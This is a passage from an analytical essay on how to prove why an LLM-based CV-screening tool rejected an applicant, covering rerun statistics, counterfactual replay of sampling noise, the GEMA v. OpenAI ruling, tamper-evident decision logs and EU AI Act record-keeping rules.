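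The known cases are too few and too varied to show how often the excuse succeeds in court. Air Canada lost. At least some claims against Houston, UnitedHealth and the software vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about automated hiring, survived attempts to dismiss them before trial. Prosecutors charged Uber's driver but not the company, although no court accepted an argument that the software was to blame. No organisation in these cases won by arguing that the machine had made the decision instead of the organisation.

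These cases are unrepresentative, however, because the people who brought them knew that a machine was involved, had some evidence and were able to sue. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2 per cent of its policyholders appeal refused claims. The payroll applicant has a rejection email and a suspicion. If the employer replies that nobody can say why the tool scored her as it did, and she gives up, the employer will have avoided blame without a court examining its excuse.

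## What can be proved by running the model again?

Chance may have played a part in the payroll applicant's refusal, and anyone who can run the same tool again can measure how large that part was. A few hundred runs of her CV show how likely a refusal was, and a few hundred more without the employment gap show whether the gap made a refusal more likely. Proving that the gap caused the refusal she received is much harder, because the tool might have refused her without it. Someone who recorded the random numbers behind the original run can sometimes test this too, but the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into words.

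### Estimating the odds of a refusal

Suppose, in invented figures, that the tool runs at temperature 1 and the vendor submits the applicant's CV 200 times with the same model, instructions and settings. She scores below 60 in 110 runs, so the estimated refusal rate is 55 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. Here it is

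$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.07$$

or 48 to 62 per cent. An employer that called the refusal a fluke would be wrong, since the tool refuses this CV about as often as it passes it, or more often.

A handful of runs would not be enough. If the true refusal rate is 55 per cent, five runs will all end in refusal in about one test in 20, and the employer could then present the tool as perfectly consistent. Yagubyan calculates that at least 33 of 50 runs must agree to rule out an even split at the usual 5 per cent level. Each run also needs fresh random numbers, because if the software reuses one seed, all 200 runs in a test may just repeat the first.

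Some suppliers disclose probabilities that can make repeated runs unnecessary. Customers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface, for example, can request the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens, before temperature and sampling affect the choice. If a tool answered with the single word "refuse" or "approve", one run could reveal the odds of each answer. A tool that writes a comment before its score would still have to be run many times, because the odds of each score depend on the comment.

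### Changing one fact

Suppose the vendor removes the eighteen-month gap, runs the altered CV another 200 times and gets 80 refusals, or 40 per cent. The estimated effect of the gap on the refusal rate is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points. If the gap had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would appear in only about three of every 1,000 such tests.

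The vendor should decide how many runs it needs before it starts. For refusal rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the usual approximation for the number of runs of each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.2475 + 0.24)}{0.15^2} \approx 170$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance, known as its power, of detecting a real difference of this size. Smaller effects take far more runs because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 40 to 43 per cent, about the size of many of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, would take roughly 4,200 runs of each version. A vendor that ran each version 20 times and found "no significant difference" would have very little evidence that no such bias exists.

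The vendor also has to decide how to remove the gap from the CV. If it fills the eighteen months with payroll work, it also adds experience, and either change could explain the better result. It could instead close the gap by moving the earlier jobs to later dates, which keeps the applicant's total experience the same. Even then, the test concerns the gap and not the illness, which her CV does not mention. If her lawyers tried 20 alterations that had no real effect, they should expect about one to look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. They need to choose the comparison in advance or correct for the number of attempts.

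### From a general effect to one refusal

A successful test would prove that the gap raises this applicant's risk of refusal. If she has to prove that it caused her refusal, she needs something more. Of every 100 runs with the gap, 55 end in refusal, but 40 would do so without it. The excess is 15, and as a share of the refusals it is

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.40}{0.55} \approx 27\%$$

If a court took this figure as the probability that the gap caused her refusal, it would find against her, because 27 per cent is well short of "more likely than not".

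The excess share passes 50 per cent only when the factor more than doubles the risk. Courts have used this "doubling of risk" rule in cases about drugs and industrial disease. In 1995, for example, an American appeals court required families who blamed birth defects on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. In the applicant's case, the refusal rate with the gap would have to exceed 80 per cent.

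Under this rule, every claimant can lose even when the bias is proved. Suppose 1,000 applicants have gaps and the same odds as she does. The tool refuses about 550 of them, when it would have refused about 400 without the gaps. At least 150 people lost an interview because of the gap, but each of the 550 can show only a 27 per cent probability of being one of them, so they would all lose if they sued individually. At a refusal rate of 85 per cent, that probability would be 53 per cent and all 850 would win, including up to 400 whom the tool would have refused anyway. This happens because, as Lord Hoffmann explained, a court treats a fact as either proved or not. A regulator deciding whether the employer may keep using the tool avoids this problem because it needs proof only of the general effect.

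Reruns are better evidence than the studies in drug cases in one respect. A drug study averages over many people, so a defendant can argue that the claimant was not typical. The reruns all use this applicant's own CV, and the only remaining uncertainty is which random numbers the original run used.

That uncertainty matters because the figure of 27 per cent assumes that the gap never helps. If the model ran twice with each of 100 sets of random numbers, once with the gap and once without, the same two refusal rates could result from very different outcomes across the pairs.

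| Result for each set of random numbers | Fewest refusals caused by the gap | Most refusals caused by the gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused with or without the gap | 40 | 0 |
| Refused only with the gap | 15 | 55 |
| Refused only without the gap | 0 | 40 |
| Passed with or without the gap | 45 | 5 |

Both columns give 55 refusals with the gap and 40 without it. But the gap caused 15 of the 55 refusals in one column and all 55 in the other, so the probability that it caused the applicant's refusal could be anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent. More reruns would give better estimates of the two refusal rates but would not narrow that range. A result below the doubling threshold therefore does not show that the gap probably made no difference. The applicant loses because she has the burden of proof, unless a legal presumption makes up for the missing evidence.

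The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this quantity the probability of necessity, since it concerns whether the outcome needed the cause. It can mislead when there are two possible causes. Suppose the employer's next check would have rejected the applicant for lacking a certificate. Removing the gap would not have got her an interview, even though the gap caused her rejection. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies Pearl's probabilities to a bank that follows its discriminatory rules only some of the time. It finds that the probabilities give the wrong cause for one woman's loan refusal unless the method also takes account of what actually happened in the steps leading to it.

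The vendor created part of this uncertainty by running the tool at temperature 1, which made the cause of her refusal harder to establish. If the tool chose between just two tokens, at temperature 0 it would always refuse her with the gap and always pass her without it, so rerunning the same model would clearly show that the gap caused the refusal.

### Replaying the same random numbers

If the tool recorded the randomness of the original run, someone can replay that run with one fact changed. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, did this with a sampling method called Gumbel-max. For every possible next token *t*, the software draws a noise value *uₜ* from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It then picks the token with the highest total of log-probability and noise:

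$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + u_t)$$

Over many runs, this method picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. It also separates the model's probabilities from the random noise, so a person can change the CV and keep the noise the same. Chatzi and colleagues store only the state of the random number generator at each step, from which the software can recreate the noise, so the record takes up little space. Reusing the original seed would not always work, because if a replay starts partway through a text, the random numbers no longer line up with the tokens.

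Suppose a version of the tool answers only "refuse" or "approve". With the gap, the log-probabilities are −0.60 for "refuse" and −0.80 for "approve". Without it, they are −0.92 and −0.51. If the recorded noise was 0.9 for "refuse" and 0.7 for "approve", adding it to the log-probabilities gives 0.30 for "refuse" and −0.10 for "approve" with the gap, so the tool refuses. Without the gap, the totals are −0.02 and 0.19, so the tool approves, which means the gap changed the result. If the noise for "refuse" had been 1.5, the tool would have refused either way. This method gives the applicant a yes or no answer about whether the gap changed the result of her own run, whereas reruns could only give her a range.

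However, the answer depends on the sampling mechanism. Gumbel-max has counterfactual stability, which means that it picks the original token again unless the change made another token more likely relative to the original. With two options, a gap that raises the odds of refusal therefore never prevents a refusal, so the gap accounts for exactly 27 per cent of refusals.

Other samplers draw one number between 0 and 1 and give each token a share of that range. Suppose such a sampler lists the likelier token first. With the gap, any number below 0.55 means "refuse". Without it, "approve" is the likelier token, and any number below 0.60 means "approve". Every number that led to a refusal would therefore have led to an approval without the gap, so the gap accounts for 100 per cent of refusals. The refusal rates are the same as before, and only the order in which the programmer chose to list the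 tokens has changed.

An expert can therefore answer a factual question by replay only if the replay uses the same sampler as the tool did. If nobody recorded the noise, the expert can still infer what it might have been. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw noise values that would have produced the observed text, then use them to generate the alternative. They have to assume the Gumbel mechanism, because different mechanisms can behave identically in every rerun but give different counterfactuals. In the applicant's case, their method would return 27 per cent again.

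Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that the replay method misdescribes language models, because their designers intend the models' choices to be random. On this view, the result of one run is no evidence of what a different CV would have produced, so we need only run the model on the changed CV. The applicant would have had a 60 per cent chance of passing without the gap, which might seem enough to win her case.

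But a court should not treat that figure as the probability that the gap caused her refusal. Suppose the tool refuses an applicant 40 per cent of the time whether or not his CV includes his middle initial. If it refuses him once, Beckers's method gives a 60 per cent chance that he would have passed without the initial, although the initial has no effect on his odds. He would have the same chance if the tool were run again on his unchanged CV. Beckers is concerned with explaining models rather than with legal proof, and an advantage of the method for explanation is that anyone with access to a model can use it.

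### What goes wrong in long outputs

Replay is most convincing when the decision is a single token. In a long text, one changed word alters the probabilities of every later word, so the replay soon applies the recorded noise to sentences that the original run never contained. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and replayed the same noise. The opening stayed the same, but Lyra has lost everyone she loved by the end, while Maeve is reunited with a lost sailor. Across 4,000 shorter tests, replayed texts still differed from the originals, though less than texts generated with fresh noise did.

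If the screening tool writes a comment before its score, a replay without the gap may soon differ little from an ordinary rerun. Removing a middle initial might also reverse the result. The vendor should therefore run replays with irrelevant changes too. If these reverse the refusal about as often as removing the gap does, the replay is weak evidence about whether the gap caused the refusal.

Replaying the noise can also mislead when the same label means different things in the original and altered scenes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear. In an altered scene with a lion, option 2 means facing the lion. Replaying the noise favours option 2 again, so a cautious player appears reckless. The paper proposes comparing the meanings of the choices instead, such as "cautious"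 or "courageous", using a method that needs no access to the model's internals. For the applicant, the relevant meanings would be "interview" and "reject", whatever the comment says. However, the method estimates what would happen across a group of similar outputs, so she would lose the definite answer about her own run.

When a tool works in several steps, rerunning it can also help show which step caused the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an AI agent from a chosen step onwards and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. If the screening tool summarised the CV, looked up the hiring guidelines and then scored the summary, the vendor could redo the summary many times and see whether the refusals stopped. But redoing an early step also regenerates everything after it, so a harmless step can appear influential. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a rerun still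 changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. The paper also reports how often a replayed model repeats its original action, because models running on a supplier's servers do not replay exactly. The method found the right step in small artificial systems with known causes, but it has not yet been tested in a real dispute.

### When the output itself rules out chance

A Munich court has already had to decide what repeated outputs prove about a model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, with online search switched off. They kept screenshots of the answers, which contained large parts of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models hold learned patterns rather than copies, and that users are responsible for what their prompts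 produce.

The Landgericht München I ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the headnotes of the official text, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish that a model has memorised a work by comparing the work with the model's answer to a simple prompt, without locating the lyrics at a particular place inside the model. The court ruled out chance as the explanation because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's summary of the ruling.

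Even if a model had a 50 per cent chance of guessing each token correctly, it would get 100 in a row right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A single long match can therefore rule out coincidence in a way that hundreds of refusals cannot, because a refusal is one of only two possible results and can always occur by chance.

The court also rejected the argument that users were responsible. It accepted that an operator may lose control over an output if a user provokes it, but held that simple prompts do not do this. GEMA's test was not entirely neutral, because it put some questions to custom versions of the chatbot whose instructions described it as an expert that could reproduce lyrics correctly and completely. GEMA also put questions to the standard chatbot, which makes this objection less serious. The applicant's lawyers would do well to submit only her CV and the vendor's own instructions,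 so that nobody could say they had provoked the result.

GEMA also argued that a trained model always computes the same probabilities for the same input, and that variation enters afterwards through sampling, which OpenAI chose to use and could switch off. This argument bears on every claim of randomness. GEMA is right about sampling, but it overlooks the small rounding differences that occur on busy servers.

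The ruling against OpenAI is not final. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists it as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, the Regional Court ruled against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again held that a model copies a work if people can get the original out of it, and that this contradicts an English ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

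### Does a black box defeat causation and intent?

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, doubts that existing legal tests can cope with opaque systems, because the tests depend on evidence of human behaviour. Lawyers can cross-examine a person and read their emails, and courts know roughly how people tend to act. A black-box model provides no such evidence. Its makers and users may be unable to foresee its decisions, so those decisions are weak evidence of what anyone intended.

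An opaque model can provide better evidence than a person of whether a fact affected a decision, so Bathaee is too pessimistic about causation. A lawyer can change one fact in the model's input, run it 200 times and count the refusals without understanding how the model works. This test is impossible with a human recruiter, who can't assess the same CV 200 times without remembering the earlier attempts.

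The argument about intent is stronger. Reruns might prove that the gap raises the refusal rate to 55 per cent, but not that anyone wanted this. They become relevant to intent once someone at the employer has seen the results, because an employer that then keeps using the tool can no longer say that it did not know.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale for liability. Where AI only assists a human decision, the ordinary tests should mostly still work. Where it acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users set and how carefully they monitored it. The employer in the applicant's case would do badly on this scale, because it let an opaque tool send rejections overnight with nobody checking them. Bathaee rejects detailed transparency rules because they would burden new firms and might demand something technically impossible, and rejects liability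 without fault because it would not encourage precautions against harms that nobody can foresee.

### What defeats a rerun

All these tests require the system that made the decision, which may no longer exist. OpenAI withdrew one of the two models in the GEMA case from its German chatbot in April 2025, more than six months before the judgment. GEMA had screenshots, but screenshots of one refusal would not help the applicant estimate a refusal rate. If her vendor's supplier has retired the model, reruns on its successor are only weak evidence of how the original behaved.

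If the vendor has reworded the prompt since the refusal and kept no copy of the original, 200 runs will give a precise refusal rate, but for a different tool. The employer might present a favorable result from the new version as evidence about the old one.

The model and the prompt often still exist, but the applicant has no access to them. She could put her CV into a public chatbot, but without the vendor's instructions the scores would mean little. The vendor can run the full test but may prefer not to. The supplier's terms may also forbid automated testing, or the vendor's terms may stop the employer from disclosing the results. In that case the evidence is obtainable, but the firms that say nobody can know why the tool refused her have agreed to terms that prevent them from producing or sharing it.

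## What records would let someone reconstruct a decision?

A rerun of the payroll applicant's CV is good evidence about her refusal only if it uses the same model, instructions and settings as the original decision, so someone must have stored them. A decision record is everything stored about one automated decision that would let someone check or replay it later. For a CV-screening tool, a full record would take up little space, and standard cryptography can reveal whether anyone has altered it. Many companies keep only part of this. From December 2027, EU law will require hiring tools to keep logs, but it lets companies decide almost all of what the logs contain.

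### What the record has to contain

In the applicant's case, a full record would hold ten items.

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The CV as the model received it | Did the software misread or cut anything? |
| The exact model version | Which model does an expert have to rerun? |
| The full prompt, including the vendor's instructions | What did the vendor tell the model to look for? |
| Retrieved documents, such as hiring guidelines | What else did the model read? |
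| Results from other tools, such as a date calculator | Did another program supply a wrong fact? |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | How much could chance matter, and which random numbers did the software use? |
| The server's chips, software and batch settings | Could rounding have changed a close result? |
| The output, with the probability of each token | How near was the model to a different answer? |
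| The pass mark and any later processing | What turned a 54 into a rejection? |
| What any person saw, did and changed | Did anyone have a real chance to stop it? |

The record has to identify the exact model version, not just a name that always points to the latest one. It also has to include the text that reached the model, which may differ from the CV the applicant sent because software that converts a PDF to text can drop a column or scramble dates. Comparing the stored text with the CV would reveal such an error without rerunning the model.

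The token probabilities show how close the decision was, at least given the comment the model had already written. If the model gave "54" a 31 per cent probability and "61" a 29 per cent probability, the employer can hardly claim that the tool found her clearly unsuitable. But the employer can't attribute the refusal to chance if scores below 60 had a combined probability of 90 per cent.

A seed alone may not reproduce the output, because a different order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). The record therefore also has to identify the server's chips and software. In a test of *EigenAI* (2026), a system built for repeatable output, two servers with the same type of chip and identical software gave exactly the same results in 10,000 runs. Switching to an older type of chip shifted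 the logits by about one ten-millionth. Such a shift rarely changes a word, but it makes an exact comparison fail.

Exact replay may not always be necessary. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting a language model's work vary and controlling only the point at which a result takes effect. Before each run, a company decides which properties of the result matter and what conditions the result must meet, and records the prompt, model version and settings. Afterwards it records the starting state, the steps the model took, whether the result met the conditions, and the final state.

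They designed this for software development, where two different programs can both pass the same tests. It suits hiring less well. The employer can treat runs that score the applicant 54 and 56 as equivalent, but not runs that score her 54 and 63. Mandl and colleagues would treat that difference as a question of how robust the process is, not as a failure of control. But the difference is the applicant's whole complaint, so her record should let someone replay the decision.

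People's actions are the hardest thing to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are inadequate for high-risk work that people share with AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. An entry such as "approved, 14:03" would not show whether a recruiter had studied the CV, but recording how long she spent on it means watching employees closely. Kroll adds that accountability depends on records of how people created a system. The employer should therefore keep records of who set the pass mark at 60 and what evidence they had for it.

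### Evidence split among several firms

Companies that connect their own software to an AI service often log only the inputs and outputs, according to *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov for the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Such logs often lack the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration, thresholds and later processing. An employer with a log like this would have the applicant's CV and the number 54, but little to show how the system got from one to the other.

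Piernot also warns that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. In the applicant's case, the employer knows the pass mark and what its staff did. The vendor has the instructions and the retrieved documents. The firm that runs the language model knows which version was used and on what hardware, and may be the only one able to log the seed. If the vendor keeps its records for a year but the model firm deletes its own after 30 days, the full record is no longer available after that.

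The firms could fix this without pooling their data by putting the same reference number on their records of each decision, agreeing on how long to keep those records, and promising to produce them in a dispute. The employer is in the best position to insist on these terms because it can refuse to rent a tool without them, whereas the applicant has no contract with either supplier.

### How to make a record hard to falsify

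A record is weak evidence if its owner can rewrite it. After receiving the applicant's letter, the employer might change the tool's comment from "long unexplained absence" to "no payroll experience". A hash function can expose such a change. It turns any file into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. For the hash functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

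To link its records, the employer's software can build a hash chain. It combines each new record with the previous hash and computes a new hash from both:

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1})$$

*rₙ* is the *n*th record and *H* is the hash function. If the applicant's record is number 4,182, altering it changes hash 4,182, which changes hash 4,183 and every later hash.

The employer could still alter a record and recompute the whole chain in seconds, so it also has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the date, or the employer can publish it. One hash each night covers every record so far and reveals nothing useful about their contents. If the employer later rewrites one of those records, the new chain will not match the earlier hash. The employer could falsify a record undetected only before that night's hash went out.

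A hash chain does not prove that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every decision. The employer could reduce the second problem by including the hash of the applicant's record in her rejection email. She could not read the record from the hash, but the employer could not later produce a different record or plausibly claim that none had existed.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that organisations also fix their rules in advance with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. In a simple version, the vendor computes a hash of its instructions together with a random secret key and publishes the hash before applications open. The key stops outsiders from discovering the instructions by hashing likely wordings. Years later, the vendor can reveal the instructions and the key, and a court can check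 that they match the published hash. A match shows that the vendor did not write the instructions after seeing who applied, or tone them down after a complaint.

A vendor that has made a cryptographic commitment to a record can still refuse to reveal it. But a refusal would show that the vendor was withholding the record or had destroyed it, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that an overseer might then assume the worst about its contents.

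### Random numbers fixed before anyone sees the case

Chance makes tampering easy to hide. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands tails once in 100 flips. If a decision depends on it, nobody can show that a particular tails was improper, and a dishonest operator can keep flipping until it gets the result it wants. Suppose the screening tool would refuse a strong candidate only 10 per cent of the time. If someone at the employer ran her CV 20 times, the probability of at least one refusal would be

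$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

Someone who runs the system several times could save one refusal and delete the other runs. The saved record would be genuine, and replaying it would produce the same refusal.

To prevent this, the seed has to be out of the operator's control by the time the operator sees the case. In the scheme Kroll and colleagues suggest, the vendor picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it long before applications open. The applicant enters her own random number on the application form. The software makes the seed by combining both numbers with an identifier that the vendor cannot change, and perhaps with a random value from a trusted third party. Neither of them can steer the result, because the vendor chose its number before seeing hers and she does not know the vendor's. An auditor can later open the commitment, recompute the seed and check that the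 tool used it.

The vendor could also manipulate the result in other ways. If applicants receive successive numbers from one random sequence, the vendor could reorder the applicants until each got a number that produced the result it wanted, so it may have to commit to the order too. With a language model, adding a space to the prompt might also change the answer, so the vendor would have to commit to the prompt and the software that prepares each CV before it saw the applications.

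The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the US diversity visa lottery, which grants 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Its software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Some entrants suspected that the government picked the winners, and winners risked reprisals from people who believed the winners had secretly worked with the United States.

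The US diversity visa lottery for fiscal year 2012 failed because of a programming error. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), managers had replaced a commercial program that had worked for years with one that a contractor wrote. The new program drew 98 per cent of the winners from the first two days of the application period. The contractor had tested whether the regional quotas and the total were right, but not whether the order was random. The department voided the results and reran the lottery. Some of the original winners sued, but the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, held that they had no right to enforce the results of an unlawful lottery.

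With commitments and a verifiable seed, the department could have proved that it ran the draw it had announced, without publishing anyone's name. This would not by itself have caught the programming error, because the department could have committed to the faulty program and run it faithfully. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an auditor to check that the committed program follows the law. Similarly, committing to a prompt that unfairly penalised gaps in a CV would not make the prompt fair.

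### Checking an output when the arithmetic varies

Even with a full record, an auditor who reran the tool might get slightly different text, because servers add numbers in different orders and so round their sums differently. The difference could also mean that the vendor falsified the log. Researchers have developed tests that help distinguish these explanations.

The method of Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, does not generate the text again. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the whole logged text at once, including the output, and the model computes the logits at every position. This way, one early difference cannot derail the rest of the comparison. The stored seed supplies the noise from the original run. At each position, the auditor finds the token *t̂* with the highest total of logit and noise, and compares it with the logged token *t\**:

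$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T u_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T u_{t^*})$$

Here *z* is a token's logit, *u* is its noise value and *T* is the temperature. If the two tokens are the same, the gap *δ* is zero. A tiny gap suggests rounding, because the tokens were almost tied. A large gap suggests that the model in the record would not have chosen the logged token.

In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the total was 0.30 for "refuse" and −0.10 for "approve". A log containing "approve" would be suspicious because its total was 0.40 lower. If the totals had been 0.300 and 0.299, the auditor would have to accept either answer.

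In tests on three open models, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then measured how well the method caught faulty set-ups when it raised false alarms for only 1 per cent of honest ones. After 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly identify servers that had compressed the model to save money. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the standard version of the test had to allow for different types of chip, it could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in the largest model.

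These numbers are a problem for the applicant because a one-line comment and a score might total only 30 tokens. An auditor would need about ten such outputs to detect heavy compression and roughly 30 to 170 to detect subtler faults. The method is therefore better at showing that the vendor's system ran as claimed that month than at ruling out a subtle fault in one refusal. A crude forgery should be easier to catch, because replacing a 74 with a 54 would usually leave a large gap at that token. But the experiments tested faulty configurations and sampling errors, not forged decisions.

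*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model's activations instead. Every 32 tokens, the server stores the 128 largest values from the model's last layer as a 258-byte fingerprint. An auditor recomputes the values and counts how many differ in their exponent, which sets a number's rough size. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 differed. When the researchers secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed. With a cut-off of 38, the test made no errors.

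This result is perfect partly because Ong and colleagues chose the cut-off after analysing the same kind of error measurements. They also warn that small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect. Still, a fingerprint might reveal whether the vendor had deleted an instruction about career gaps before giving its prompt to a court.

An activation fingerprint cannot show whether the model generated the logged words. A vendor could type an output such as "54" itself, run the model over that text and get a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining fingerprints with the seed-based test when an application needs the highest confidence.

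Both methods require the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download an open model's weights, but for a closed model the auditor needs the owner's cooperation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on untrusted contributors' computers, explains that an auditor using TOPLOC can work up to 100 times faster than the original computation and save more time by checking only a random sample of outputs. Contributors don't know which work the auditor will check, so they have a reason to do all of it honestly.

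Random checks are much better at catching widespread falsification than at catching a single falsified record. If a vendor had falsified 100 of 10,000 records, an auditor who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had falsified only the applicant's, the chance would be 3 per cent. Her complaint matters because it identifies the record to check.

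### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act treats most tools for screening job applicants as high-risk. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not mention reconstructing an individual decision.

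The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for hiring. Biometric logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, presents roughly this list as the minimum for every high-risk system, but even this list lacks the model version and the prompt. A hiring tool that logged only the time of each score and any crashes could arguably comply. But the article also requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which gives a regulator grounds to demand more.

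Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it. Each company must keep only the logs it controls, so the employer does not have to keep logs that only the vendor holds. The firm that runs the underlying language model may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring tool. Article 25 requires the vendor and such a supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, and that agreement could cover the supplier's logs.

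Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives an injured person three years from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A patient who discovers after a year that diagnostic software injured them could sue in time and still find that the provider had lawfully deleted the logs. The AI Act makes providers keep technical documentation for ten years, so the patient's lawyers might learn how the software was supposed to work but not what it did in this case.

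The payroll applicant probably could not use the directive, because it covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost interview. Discrimination claims often have a deadline much shorter than three years. But she may not learn for months that a tool rejected her, and a regulator investigating a pattern would need records from many applicants over a longer period.

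The AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet, so if the employer rejected the applicant today, the Act would not require anyone to have kept a log. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that this amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, and the rules generally apply to them only if their design changes significantly.

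Technical standards could supply the missing detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, describes drafts of an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European one, EN 18229-1. The international draft covers routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions, but sets no fixed format. The information it lists for logging is mainly about errors and how the system handled them, along with context such as timestamps and component identifiers. Going by this summary, the logs could record a crash in more detail than an unfair refusal by a tool that was working normally.

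Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication of the European standard on 30 May 2027 (*prEN 18229-1*) and of the European version of the international standard on 14 June 2027 (*prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). Vendors would then have about six months to adapt before the duties for hiring tools begin.

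### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Keeping fuller records means storing more information about people, often without asking them. This became a public dispute when The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and sought evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September, after the two sides reached an agreement. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

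The applicant needs one record about herself, much of which is the CV she sent to the employer, whereas the publishers wanted millions of strangers' conversations to find a pattern across users. The employer could encrypt each record, open it only in a dispute and delete it after the deadline for claims. If the hash chain links commitments instead of the records, deleting a record and its key does not break the chain. EU data protection law also lets people ask a company to keep data they need for a legal claim, even if the company no longer needs it.

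Keeping these records still reduces privacy, because the employer would store the CVs of thousands of people who never complain. Some of those CVs mention illnesses, and hackers might steal them. This is a good reason to limit how long the employer keeps records and who can read them, but it does not justify deleting a record after somebody has challenged the decision.

Text records are cheap to store. If each record took 100 kilobytes, 100,000 applications would need 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Activations take far more space. Ong and colleagues calculate that storing only the last layer's activations for 100,000 long queries to a large model would take 6.7 terabytes, but their fingerprints reduce this about a thousandfold and add about a quarter of a millisecond per token. Keeping old models usable is harder than storing records, because someone has to maintain compatible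 chips and software. Repeatable arithmetic slows a model down, but the seed-based test does not need it because it tolerates small rounding differences.

Companies also object that a full record would expose trade secrets. Kroll and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate, since a tax authority that published the signs of fraud it looks for would help people evade tax. But a vendor that has published a cryptographic commitment to its prompt can keep the prompt itself from competitors and applicants until a court orders the vendor to disclose it, possibly under a confidentiality order.

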